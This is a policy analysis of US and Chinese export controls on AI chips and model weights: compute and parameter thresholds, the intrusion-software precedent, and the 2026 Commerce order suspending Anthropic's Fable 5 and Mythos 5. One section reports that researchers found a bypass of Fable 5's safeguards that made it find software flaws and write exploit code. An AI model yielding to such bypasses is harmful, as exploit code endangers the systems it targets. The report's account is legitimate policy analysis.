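The 2022 limits were just low enough to cover the A100, Nvidia's previous leading chip, which has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 4,990 and a connection speed of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers, cutting their connection speeds to 400 gigabytes per second but leaving their main AI processing speeds unchanged. The H800 kept a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the limit, but needed no licence under the entry because it did not meet the connection-speed condition.

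A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rewrote the entry. It dropped the connection test and added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023) gives the new limits:

| Part of entry 3A090 | Either | Or |
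|---|---|---|
| Paragraph a | TPP of at least 4,800 | TPP of at least 1,600 and density of at least 5.92 |
| Paragraph b | TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and density from 1.6 up to 5.92 | TPP of at least 1,600 and density from 3.2 up to 5.92 |

BIS added density to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match a large one. The H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres and a density of about 19. If Nvidia cut the design into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,960, which is below 4,800, but paragraph a would still apply because the density would still be 19. If Nvidia cut it into ten, each chip would have a TPP of about 1,580 and fall outside the paragraph, but the buyer would have to connect ten times as many chips and would lose speed. The density threshold of 5.92 is the density of a chip with a TPP of 4,800 and an area of 811 square millimetres, close to the largest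 size that factories can print in one piece.

Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes another precaution for chips in a "gray zone", which are below the main limits but contrary to the rule's purpose. Exporters have to notify BIS before exporting them, and BIS can then restrict them.

Nvidia also designed its H20 chip to stay within the new limits. It scored about 2,370, just under the 2,400 threshold, and had a density of about 2.9, just under 3.2. Its limited processing power made it weak for training models, but it was good for running them because it had faster memory than the H100, and memory speed largely determines how fast a chip can generate text. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed an export licence, and that summer it agreed to grant licences.

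The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, added memory bandwidth to the criteria for reviewing licence applications. Chips above the 2023 limits still need a licence for China, but the bureau now decides case by case, instead of presuming denial, if a chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule names two chips that qualify, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The AMD chip has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. Officials set these limits just above the specifications of existing chips, whereas Nvidia had twice designed new chips to fit under earlier limits.

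The exporter must also show that American customers won't face delays, limit shipments to China and Macau to no more than half of its American sales of the product, and have an independent American laboratory test samples. The Computer & Internet Lawyer's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that chips entering the United States for this testing would presumably incur a new 25 per cent tariff. President Trump announced the easing on 8 December 2025.

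Regulators have since applied TPP to whole data centres too. A November 2026 rule on remote access sets a limit of 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

### Intrusion software, an entry without a number

In December 2013, Wassenaar members added controls related to "intrusion software", after reports that Western companies had sold hacking tools to repressive governments. The definition identifies such software by its function. It must evade monitoring tools or defeat a device's protections, and it must also extract or change data, or alter a program's normal operation so that it runs someone else's instructions. The entry covered the systems for making, operating and delivering intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself.

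Security researchers objected that the control on intrusion software described much of their work. To prove a flaw is real, a researcher often writes a short program that exploits it. Companies hire testers to attack their networks with the same kinds of delivery tools that criminals use. A researcher in Berlin who emailed an American company to explain how to exploit its product could be exporting technology for developing intrusion software, even though the purpose was to get the flaw fixed. When BIS proposed an American version in 2015, critics warned that companies would need licences for routine exchanges, including some between colleagues of different nationalities in the same office. BIS dropped the proposal and sought to renegotiate the control with the other members.

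In 2017, the members exempted technology shared for "vulnerability disclosure" (reporting a flaw to those responsible for fixing it) and "cyber incident response". They also narrowed the part about operating intrusion software to "command and control", and exempted certain tools for authorised software updates. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) put the revised controls into American law, almost eight years after the original agreement.

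This is the closest export control precedent for a capability threshold. Software for attack and software for defence perform the same function, so the members could not separate them by refining the description of the software, and they exempted particular activities instead. A threshold for models has the same difficulty. The ability to find unknown software flaws counts towards OpenAI's "Critical" rating, but a hospital's security team would also want a model with that ability.

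A capability threshold for models can at least specify a level of ability. The 2013 definition didn't, so it covered a student's simple exploit as well as a professional's. A threshold that is too broad also does less damage if crossing it leads to tests and safeguards, rather than requiring researchers to get a licence for every exchange.

An export directive based on capability could repeat the mistake of 2013. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, over fears that users could get around Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* quotes journalist Shakeel Hashim's objection that the directive rested on no formal test or agreed threshold. Without either, other developers could not tell whether their models might face a similar order.

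### Technology "required" for a controlled item

Much of the know-how behind a controlled item is also useful for harmless ones. The EAR therefore generally control only the technology "required" for the item, which is the portion "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the controlled performance, characteristics or functions.

The regulations illustrate the term "required" with a product that needs a licence if it runs at 400 megahertz or more. Production techniques A, B and C can make one that runs at 399 megahertz. Adding D and E raises the speed to 400 or more. Only D and E are "required", even though the faster product also depends on A, B and C.

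If the worked model could explain how to build a chemical reactor covered by entry 2B350, it would be hard to find the part of the model that was peculiarly responsible. Developers don't assign parameters to subjects, and the parameters that help with a question about titanium welding may also help to write a cover letter. The model's "experts" don't help, because they generally don't correspond to subjects that a licensing officer would recognise. The weights as a whole are more like A, B and C, since they are necessary for the answer but mostly serve other purposes.

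A smaller component could meet the test, such as an adapter, a separate file in which developers can store the results of fine-tuning. If the original model could not design the reactor but could with an adapter trained on confidential drawings, the adapter would correspond to D and E. The drawings would probably meet the test too, and so might an answer that reproduced them.

The analysis changes if the model is itself the controlled item. With a capability threshold, "required" technology would include a training method that lifted a model over the threshold, but not the standard code that every developer uses. The test works badly with a compute threshold, because the things most responsible for exceeding 10^26 operations are chips, electricity and the software that keeps large clusters running, and none of these explains why the model can do something dangerous. BIS avoided the problem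 in January 2025 by listing certain model weights directly in entry 4E091. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS removed the entry this November.

### Keeping the numbers current

Wassenaar members revise their lists every year, but national law is slow to follow. For computers, a 1998 U.S. statute also requires a report to Congress 60 days before a new limit takes effect. Members agreed to raise the limit in December 2009, but the report didn't reach Congress until February 2011, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*. They agreed to another increase in December 2015, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) appeared nine months later. The increase to 70 weighted teraflops took fifteen months. If training compute for leading models grew fourfold a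 year, it would grow more than fivefold during a delay that long, and the new limit would be out of date when it took effect.

The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) proposed avoiding such delays by indexing the limits to advances in computing. Indexing would keep ordinary machines free of controls, but it would also release computers that were still fast enough for a dangerous job, since the job doesn't become harder when computers improve. So although an index can track the minimum threshold, set by ordinary machines, someone still has to check the maximum, set by the dangerous job. Goodman and his co-authors recommended reviewing both at least once a year, and observed that governments tended to wait until industry pressure built up.

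Export limits on computer performance mostly rose because ordinary machines kept getting faster. Officials could likewise raise the FRONTIER Act's compute threshold but not lower it, although better algorithms are a reason to lower it. The chip rules are a better guide because BIS tightened them in 2023 when it found a gap and relaxed its licensing policy in 2026.

Issuing rules quickly has drawbacks. Companies complained that BIS had issued the 2022 chip rule without enough consultation and that only a small group of specialists could understand it. BIS disagreed but simplified the calculation in 2023. It also argued that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. That reason for acting quickly is weaker when a law imposes duties on developers, though a company might still rush to release a model before the deadline.

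Entries can also stay on the lists long after they stop serving their purpose. In 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security removed a set of manufacturing data that had not changed since 1996, although makers of golf clubs and cars had come to use the processes it described. In the 2006 computer rule, officials identified a figure of 500 Mtops in a section on licence processing that they had "repeatedly overlooked" while raising the main limit. The rule also kept an anti-terrorism limit of 6 Mtops, about the speed of an Intel 386 chip from the 1980s, and converted it to 0.00001 WT.

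AI law could easily develop the same problem. California, New York and Illinois have each written a threshold of 10^26 operations into statute, and the FRONTIER Act would add it to federal law. If Congress passes the act and leaves the state laws in place, correcting the threshold everywhere would take four separate decisions.

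## Model weights on export control lists

The United States and China have each written an export control list entry for AI models, separate from their rules on chips. The American entry, ECCN 4E091, was in the regulations from January 2025 until November 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never enforced it. The Chinese entry is part of a draft published in October 2026. Neither country has made any licensing decisions under its entry, so a comparison has to rest mostly on the wording.

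### What ECCN 4E091 covered

BIS created the control list entry for model weights in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, issued in the last days of the Biden administration. The entry covered the "parameters" of any model trained with 10^26 or more operations, and defined parameters as any values learned in training.

BIS's reasons for setting the threshold at 10^26 training operations resemble those behind the floor and ceiling of the old supercomputer limits. Models trained with fewer operations were already stored on computers around the world, and foreign developers offered similar ones, so controlling them would have achieved little. To judge the danger above the threshold, BIS relied on government experts, who agreed that the next generation of models would make it significantly easier to threaten national security.

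Entry 4E091 used the same 6 × P × D formula for training compute as the European Commission, but it was much stricter about distillation. The Commission ignores the compute used to train a teacher model. Under 4E091, a developer had to add that compute to the student's total if unpublished text from one teacher accounted for more than 10 per cent of the student's training operations. A developer with several closed teachers added only the compute from the largest training run. For example, a student trained with only 4.8 × 10^24 operations would have counted as a model above 10^26 if half its training text was the private output of a closed teacher trained with 1.2 × 10^26.

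The licence requirement applied to every destination, including allies. BIS argued that a single leak could give a terrorist group permanent use of a model, and that anyone who obtained the weights could copy them and send them anywhere. It would presume denial of licences for most destinations but approval for 18 partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan.

Many companies from those places would not have needed to apply for a licence. *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), the regulatory text in the AGORA archive of AI laws, sets out an exception for companies with their headquarters and ultimate parent in the United States or one of the 18 partners. They could have received covered weights even in a third country, if the storage met security guidelines and the site was not in Macau or a restricted country such as China or Russia. A British bank could have kept a covered model in a secure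 data centre in Singapore. An Indian company's London office would have needed a licence, though BIS would have presumed approval.

The rule's licence requirement for weights did not cover deemed exports to employees of companies based in the United States or the partner countries. An American laboratory could therefore have let its Chinese or Indian engineers in the United States work on a covered model without applying for a licence.

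### Foreign models trained on American-derived chips

BIS used a "foreign direct product" rule to extend the entry to models that had never been in the United States. Such a rule applies American export law to a foreign-made item because of the technology used to make it. In the version for weights, a data centre counted as a "plant" and its chips could be a "major component". If the chips were on the control list and subject to the EAR, so were the weights of any closed model the data centre produced using more than 10^26 operations.

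For example, a laboratory in Abu Dhabi that trained such a model on Nvidia chips could have needed an American licence to sell the weights to a company in Kenya. Fine-tuning the model on uncontrolled chips would not have removed the requirement. BIS considered it impossible to train a model with more than 10^26 operations without advanced chips and related equipment, and found that many foreign developers were using equipment made with American technology. In practice, the rule would have covered most of the world's largest closed models.

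The rule would have been hard to enforce against a developer with no American staff or assets, but such a developer might still have rented American computers. The rule warned cloud companies that helping most foreign customers train a covered model created a substantial risk of an unlicensed export. The companies were expected to ask whether the customer planned to export the weights.

### The three exclusions

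The entry did not cover published weights, however much compute was used to train them. At the time, BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged that the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks "for now". As examples of who benefits, it mentioned small research groups studying AI safety and small companies building translation tools. It said the government would keep monitoring the risks.

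**Closed models built on published ones** were also excluded from the entry if the extra training did not exceed 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 per cent of a benchmark figure, whichever was higher. (The rule's introduction gives 2 × 10^25 instead of 2.5 × 10^25, which appears to be a mistake.) The benchmark figure was the amount of training needed to match the most capable published model. If officials had set it at 2 × 10^26, a company could have added 5 × 10^25 operations to an open model and exported the resulting closed model without a licence. That is more than four times the entire training compute of the worked model, so the exclusion allowed much more than light fine-tuning.

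The third exclusion covered closed models less capable than the best published model. BIS reasoned that nobody planning an attack would steal a closed model if a better one was free to download. To determine whether a model qualified, exporters could rely on official guidance or ask BIS to classify it.

The wording of this exclusion did not quite match its purpose. The introduction describes closed models that are "less powerful" than the best open one, but the entry compared numbers of training operations. A closed model was excluded only if its training took fewer operations than someone would need to match the best open model using the most efficient published methods. Suppose the best open model had taken 2 × 10^25 operations and its methods were public. The benchmark would then be at most 2 × 10^25, and the exclusion would have no effect, because the entry only applied from 10^26. An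 inefficient closed model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations would still have needed a licence, even if it performed worse than the open one.

The entry also specified that the benchmark figure should not fall as algorithms improved. This gave exporters some certainty, since an uncontrolled model would not become controlled because of someone else's research. The figure could still rise as better open models appeared.

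### May 2025 and November 2026

The AI Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May. On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced that it intended to rescind the rule, and BIS said it would not enforce it, as WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025) explains. The announcement was a statement of policy, and the entry stayed in the regulations. Many accounts nevertheless treat the announcement as the end of the rule. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*, for instance, reported that the department had already rescinded the rule.

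Eighteen months later, a rule on remote access to chips formally removed ECCN 4E091, along with its foreign direct product rule and the licence exception for allied companies, according to Holland & Knight. The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The Vanguard USA reports an acknowledgement in the new rule that the old one "has never been enforced". No other entry for model weights replaced ECCN 4E091.

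BIS's experience therefore provides no evidence about whether licensing weights would have prevented theft or slowed foreign developers. The government can still restrict a particular model, as it did with Anthropic's in June 2026, but the removal leaves developers without a published threshold for determining in advance which weights need a licence.

### China's draft catalogue

China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology published draft Announcement 48 on 16 October 2026. It would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. Exporters need a licence for restricted technologies and cannot export prohibited ones. The catalogue is separate from China's dual-use control list and is based on different legislation (Akin, *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions*, 2026).

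The main entry for large models would restrict more than the weights. It also covers important checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, architecture designs, and methods for making training or use more efficient. A company that emailed its training code to a foreign partner could need a licence even if it kept the weights at home. A model's core technology falls under the entry if the model meets any one of three tests:

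- **At least 10^26 FLOP of training compute.** No released Chinese model is estimated to have reached this level. According to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, Epoch AI puts the largest at roughly 2 × 10^25.
- **At least two trillion parameters.** ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. DeepSeek, Meituan, Xiaomi and Z.ai all have models near or above one trillion, and their next releases could plausibly cross the line.
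- **A place in the world's top ten.** The draft refers to rankings by mainstream testing organisations and large industrial platforms, in China or abroad. They can measure overall performance, specialised skills, worldwide usage, safety, training efficiency or other qualities.

Nobody can draw up a definite list of models that meet the third test, because the draft does not specify a ranking. A model could apparently qualify by coming tenth on one measure. Usage is an especially odd criterion, since a cheap and fairly weak model might be among the ten most used in the world.

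ChinaTalk sees the restrictions on frontier models mainly as a way to protect Chinese companies' intellectual property. The Commerce Ministry's first stated reason is safety, which better explains some of the other entries. The draft would prohibit exports of certain AI-driven technology for generating malicious code, and restrict exports of AI tools that meet specified benchmarks for finding software flaws. These entries define systems by what they do, much like the older international control on intrusion software, although many also set performance levels.

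### Models trained on sensitive data

Two further entries depend on a model's training data. The draft would prohibit exports of models trained on China's "core data", its most sensitive legal category, and offered as a service. It would restrict, but not prohibit, exports of models trained on "important data", the next category down. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes important data as information that could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety if it leaked. The newspaper's summary combines this entry with the parameter test, but a small model trained on important data could be restricted too.

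A developer could fall under these entries without sending any of the data abroad. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, gives the example of a company that trains a model on important data in China and then delivers only the weights to a foreign customer.

The restriction on important data excludes data that anyone can lawfully obtain. It also excludes models in which important data makes up no more than 0.1 per cent of the total, as long as the data does not substantially improve research into core technologies in its field, the developer takes adequate security measures, and the model does not reproduce the data in its answers. If officials measure the share in tokens, the worked model's 40 trillion training tokens could include up to 40 billion tokens of important data. Neither exclusion would exempt the model from the separate parameter test.

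### Deployment, publication and registration

IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reproduces the Commerce Ministry's official answers on how the draft would treat different ways of reaching foreign users. The treatment depends on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Installing a restricted model on computers abroad counts as a technology export. If the computers belong to the developer's own overseas cloud, where the risks are easier to control, the export may qualify for an automatic licence. The controls do not cover use through a programming interface, an app or a website, or "lightweight" versions that run on a customer's own device.

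Technology already public through open-source release or academic papers is also outside the controls. For a new open-source release, the developer would apply for an automatic licence, which the ministry says would in effect allow the export as soon as the developer files. ECCN 4E091 required no filing before publication. The Chinese approach would give the government a record of each release, and possibly a chance to intervene if it later decided automatic approval was too generous. ChinaTalk notes that developers have a reason to publish large models before the catalogue becomes final.

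One part of the announcement took effect immediately, and since 16 October exporters have had to register transfers of any technology in the draft before they happen, including transfers already under way. Registration covers selling the technology abroad, licensing it for use abroad and passing control of it to a foreign owner. The ministry can add other cases, and exporters must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list. ChinaTalk connects the rule on foreign ownership with Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, but Chinese authorities later had the deal reversed.

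Registration is not a licence, and early reports suggest it can be quick. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* cites a state media account saying that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open-source releases and overseas licensing by 22 October. Two successful cases in the first week, publicised by state media, are weak evidence of how officials would treat a more sensitive model.

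The public consultation closed on 15 November, but the catalogue does not appear to be final. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described it as a proposal. The interim registration requirement continues until the revised catalogue takes effect.

### The worked model under both lists

ECCN 4E091 would not have covered the model in the worked example, which was trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Its developer would not have needed a licence under that entry to keep the model closed, sell the weights abroad or publish them. The Chinese draft's restrictions would apply to a developer in China because the model has 2.5 trillion parameters.

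The American rules become relevant for a version trained with ten times the compute. The table assumes an American developer in the first case and a Chinese one in the second, with no core or important data in the training set.

| What the developer does | ECCN 4E091, with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP | Chinese draft, with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the weights at home and serves foreign users remotely | No licence | Outside the controls |
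| Sends the closed weights to a foreign customer | Licence, unless the exception for allied companies applies | Licence |
| Puts the closed weights on its own servers abroad | No licence in most countries if the site is secure | May qualify for an automatic licence |
| Publishes the weights for the first time | No licence | Automatic licence |
| Supplies a copy of weights that are already public | No licence | Outside the controls |

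Both governments would treat the closed weights as the most sensitive export, and neither would restrict remote use. They differ most over a first open release, but if automatic licences work as the ministry promises, the practical difference would be an extra form.

A dense model with 50 billion parameters and the same training compute would fall outside both numerical limits. It could still need a Chinese licence if it ranked in the world's top ten.

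### Fixed numbers and relative rankings

Developers can estimate their own training compute in advance, but ECCN 4E091 made the calculation harder by also counting some of the compute used to train other models. A company that bought synthetic text from another developer's closed model would have needed to know how much compute was used to train that model, which the seller might not have disclosed. The same rule made distillation a less effective way to evade the limit.

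A fixed compute threshold can also be too high for the companies it is supposed to cover. China's largest training runs would have to grow fivefold to reach 10^26 FLOP, which would take about fourteen months if they grow fourfold each year. Until then the compute test would cover none of them, which helps to explain why the draft includes other tests.

The number of parameters is even easier to establish, because engineers choose it when they design the model, but this also lets them adjust it. The worked model's developer could use fewer experts to bring the total to 1.99 trillion parameters, while keeping 50 billion active for each token. Its training compute would stay the same, and its abilities might not change much. Nvidia did something similar with the H20 chip.

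ChinaTalk considers total parameters a better measure than compute for leading Chinese models, since many use a mixture of experts to save scarce computing power. But that advantage may not last, as Alibaba announced plans in September for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times. If others follow, a limit of two trillion parameters will soon cover ordinary products, as early limits on computers did. The Chinese ministry promises to remove outdated technologies from the catalogue, but the draft contains no formula for raising the limit.

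A top-ten ranking avoids this problem, since there will always be ten models at the top. It is also harder to design around, because few developers would want to make a model worse to get it out of the top ten. A developer could more easily keep the model out of public tests, or wait for competitors to overtake it. Akin reads the draft as judging the ranking at the time of export, so a model in ninth place in March might need a licence, while the same model in twelfth place in June might not. A company negotiating a sale that takes months would struggle to predict whether it will need a licence.

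The ranking also measures a model's competitive position better than its danger. A model that helps novices make a pathogen is no safer after ten better models appear. Requiring an export licence for it might become pointless if the foreign buyer could get one of those ten instead, but the rankings can include closed models whose weights nobody can buy or download. A model's rank outside the top ten therefore doesn't show that an equally dangerous model is available elsewhere.

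Because a model needs to meet only one of the three Chinese tests to be controlled, each test partly makes up for the weaknesses of the others. A model trimmed to 1.99 trillion parameters can still meet the top-ten test. But difficult cases then depend on that test, which is the vaguest, and a careful exporter may apply for licences it doesn't need. The American entry used its relative standard only to exempt models from a fixed limit, so an exporter unsure about the comparison still knew that the rule didn't cover models below 10^26 operations. China could make its version more predictable by naming the rankings it will use or publishing a dated list of the models it considers top ten.

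## Whether using a model remotely counts as an export

ECCN 4E091 and the Chinese draft both restrict copies of a model's weights but let foreigners use the model over the internet. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department went further, telling Anthropic that the company needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to two of its models. Whether the department had that power depends largely on how the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) define an export.

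### Export, release and deemed export

Sending or taking an item out of the United States in any manner, including by email, is an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also quotes the rule for deemed exports, under which releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Showing controlled blueprints to an engineer from Iran who has since become a Canadian citizen is therefore an export to Canada. US citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons.

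A release happens when inspecting an item reveals technology or source code to a foreign person, or when someone shares technology or source code with that person orally or in writing. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that merely being able to access technology is not a release. The deemed export rule does not cover object code, the machine-readable form in which programs run. A company can therefore let a foreign employee in Texas run a controlled program, but it may need a licence to show that employee the source code.

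The table applies these definitions to an American developer that keeps the worked model closed.

| What the developer does | Is it an export? |
|---|---|
| Copies the weights to a server in Toronto | Yes, because the weights leave the country |
| Gives a Chinese engineer in San Francisco a copy of the weights | Probably, as a deemed export to China |
| Answers an ordinary prompt from a user in Paris | Probably not an export of the model, since the user receives only the answer |
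| Answers a prompt from Paris with unpublished drawings of a controlled chemical reactor | Probably an export of the drawings |

Since BIS removed 4E091, no control list entry requires a licence for the weights in the first two cases.

The second case is open to question. BIS classed model weights as technology when it wrote 4E091 (the E stands for technology), and legal commentators have mostly accepted that. But weights resemble object code, which is exempt, because nobody can learn much by reading them.

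In the fourth case, the text of the answer is itself the controlled item. The EAR define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a listed item, and it doesn't matter whether an engineer or a model wrote it. The developer might have exported the drawings without knowing that the model could produce them. Even so, the model itself would not have been exported, just as an engineer who emails a blueprint abroad exports only the blueprint.

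### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, quotes its demand for an "individually-validated license" before any export of the models, including deemed exports. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Anthropic understood the order to cover foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including its own foreign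 employees. It could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone within hours.

The two sides describe the cause differently. Amazon researchers had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of the report. By Anthropic's account, the technique got the model to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) calls this a narrow bypass that exposed minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find.

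The government's version comes from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser quoted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He added that the administration had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused.

Anthropic has published more detail, including the names of eight other models that reproduced the exploit code. It also reports that Commerce's AI testing centre examined the safeguards before and after the fix and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. These claims all come from Anthropic, which wanted its product back on sale, and neither of its statements addresses the alleged refusal. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the danger.

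On 26 June Lutnick partly relaxed the order. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a second letter, which let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations listed in an annex. Fable 5 stayed blocked. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but Commerce allowed it back first, presumably because the department knew who would be using it.

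Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also stops more harmless coding requests than before. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. He cited Anthropic's commitments to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use, and work with the government on release protocols for current and future models (Baran 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Commerce kept the right to reimpose the requirement.

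Accounts differ on how far Mythos 5 stayed restricted after that. The 30 June letter ended the licence requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. On the same day, Anthropic wrote that it had restored Mythos 5 to some American organisations and was still coordinating with the government on access for its other partners. On 1 July it announced that access to both models was back. Anthropic had chosen from the start not to make Mythos 5 a public product, and it never became one. In September the company was still limiting the successor, Mythos 5.1, to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

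### The legal basis

Lutnick's first letter was an "is informed" letter, in which BIS tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. BIS can send one without publishing a rule or inviting comments, and it had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. This one rested on two provisions:

- **Section 744.22 of the EAR** lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will serve the military intelligence of certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela.
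- **50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1)**, part of the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

The first provision concerns a limited set of countries, but the order covered every foreign national, so a nurse in Norway lost access along with any Russian intelligence officer. Commerce could reply that only a worldwide rule would stop the officer from gaining access by posing as a Norwegian. But Commerce did not explain which military-intelligence use it feared. On the second provision, four House members asked in a letter whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the statute requires (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). One of the four was Jay Obernolte, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act.

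Even if both provisions applied, an "is informed" letter could add a licence requirement to an export, but it could not turn an activity that is not an export into one.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers the government's legal framework at least "facially plausible". He separates the model's weights, its outputs and access to the running model. Weights fit export law best, but they never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer sends a prompt. A control on them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including researchers needed to fix the flaw that worried the government. Some outputs could count as technology, for example if they helped someone develop controlled hacking tools. That could justify blocking all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop such outputs, which was in dispute. Access is the weakest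 legal basis of the three, since export controls have not traditionally covered foreign use of American software that runs online.

The essay in the Harvard Law Review is more sceptical. It argues that remote use of Fable does not release the weights, architecture or source code, because the user never sees them, and that BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR. It also doubts the argument based on outputs, because Commerce restricted two models by name without identifying any controlled item that their answers would help to make. It considers answers not yet written to be "potential access" at most.

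Commerce's best reply may be that companies can use distillation, training their own models on another model's answers, to copy its abilities, as Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing. The essay responds that engineers can also reconstruct source code from object code, with difficulty, yet the deemed export rule exempts object code. That response works for foreign nationals inside the United States, but it is weaker for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country is an ordinary export. Still, distillation takes a very large number of answers, so it better justifies limiting heavy users than forbidding a single prompt.

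The essay makes the stronger argument on access. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026) lists the transactions that needed a licence: sending the model abroad, moving it between or within foreign countries, and releasing it to a foreign person in the United States. If answering a prompt is none of these, Anthropic could have kept serving customers from its American servers as long as it withheld the weights from foreign staff. But it faced possible criminal penalties, so it had little reason to test that reading.

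The Treasury's sanctions powers would not have been an easy substitute. They can reach services, and sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but the underlying statute bars controls on "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter.

Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5, tried to bring the question before a court. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June and asked a judge to vacate the order. Legion argued, among other things, that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act. That was a sensible argument, because the Act exempts most BIS decisions from ordinary judicial review. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, and no ruling appears to have followed. A judge could well treat the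 case as moot, although Legion could point out that Commerce kept the right to reimpose the requirement.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress had already considered giving Commerce clearer authority. On 12 January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act*, and sent it to the Senate. The bill would add "remote access" alongside exports throughout the Export Control Reform Act, so that BIS could require a licence for it.

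The US House text of the *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item under US export jurisdiction, through a network connection such as the internet or a cloud service, from somewhere other than where the item is. The use counts only if the Secretary of Commerce has determined that it could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The sponsors mostly talked about rented chips, but "item" is broad enough to include a model's weights. The definition doesn't mention a border, so read literally, it covers a French student in Ohio who uses a model running in Virginia.

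Representative Baumgartner, a supporter, told the House that the definition covered foreign persons of concern from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China. The text has no such limit and lets the Secretary decide which uses are risky.

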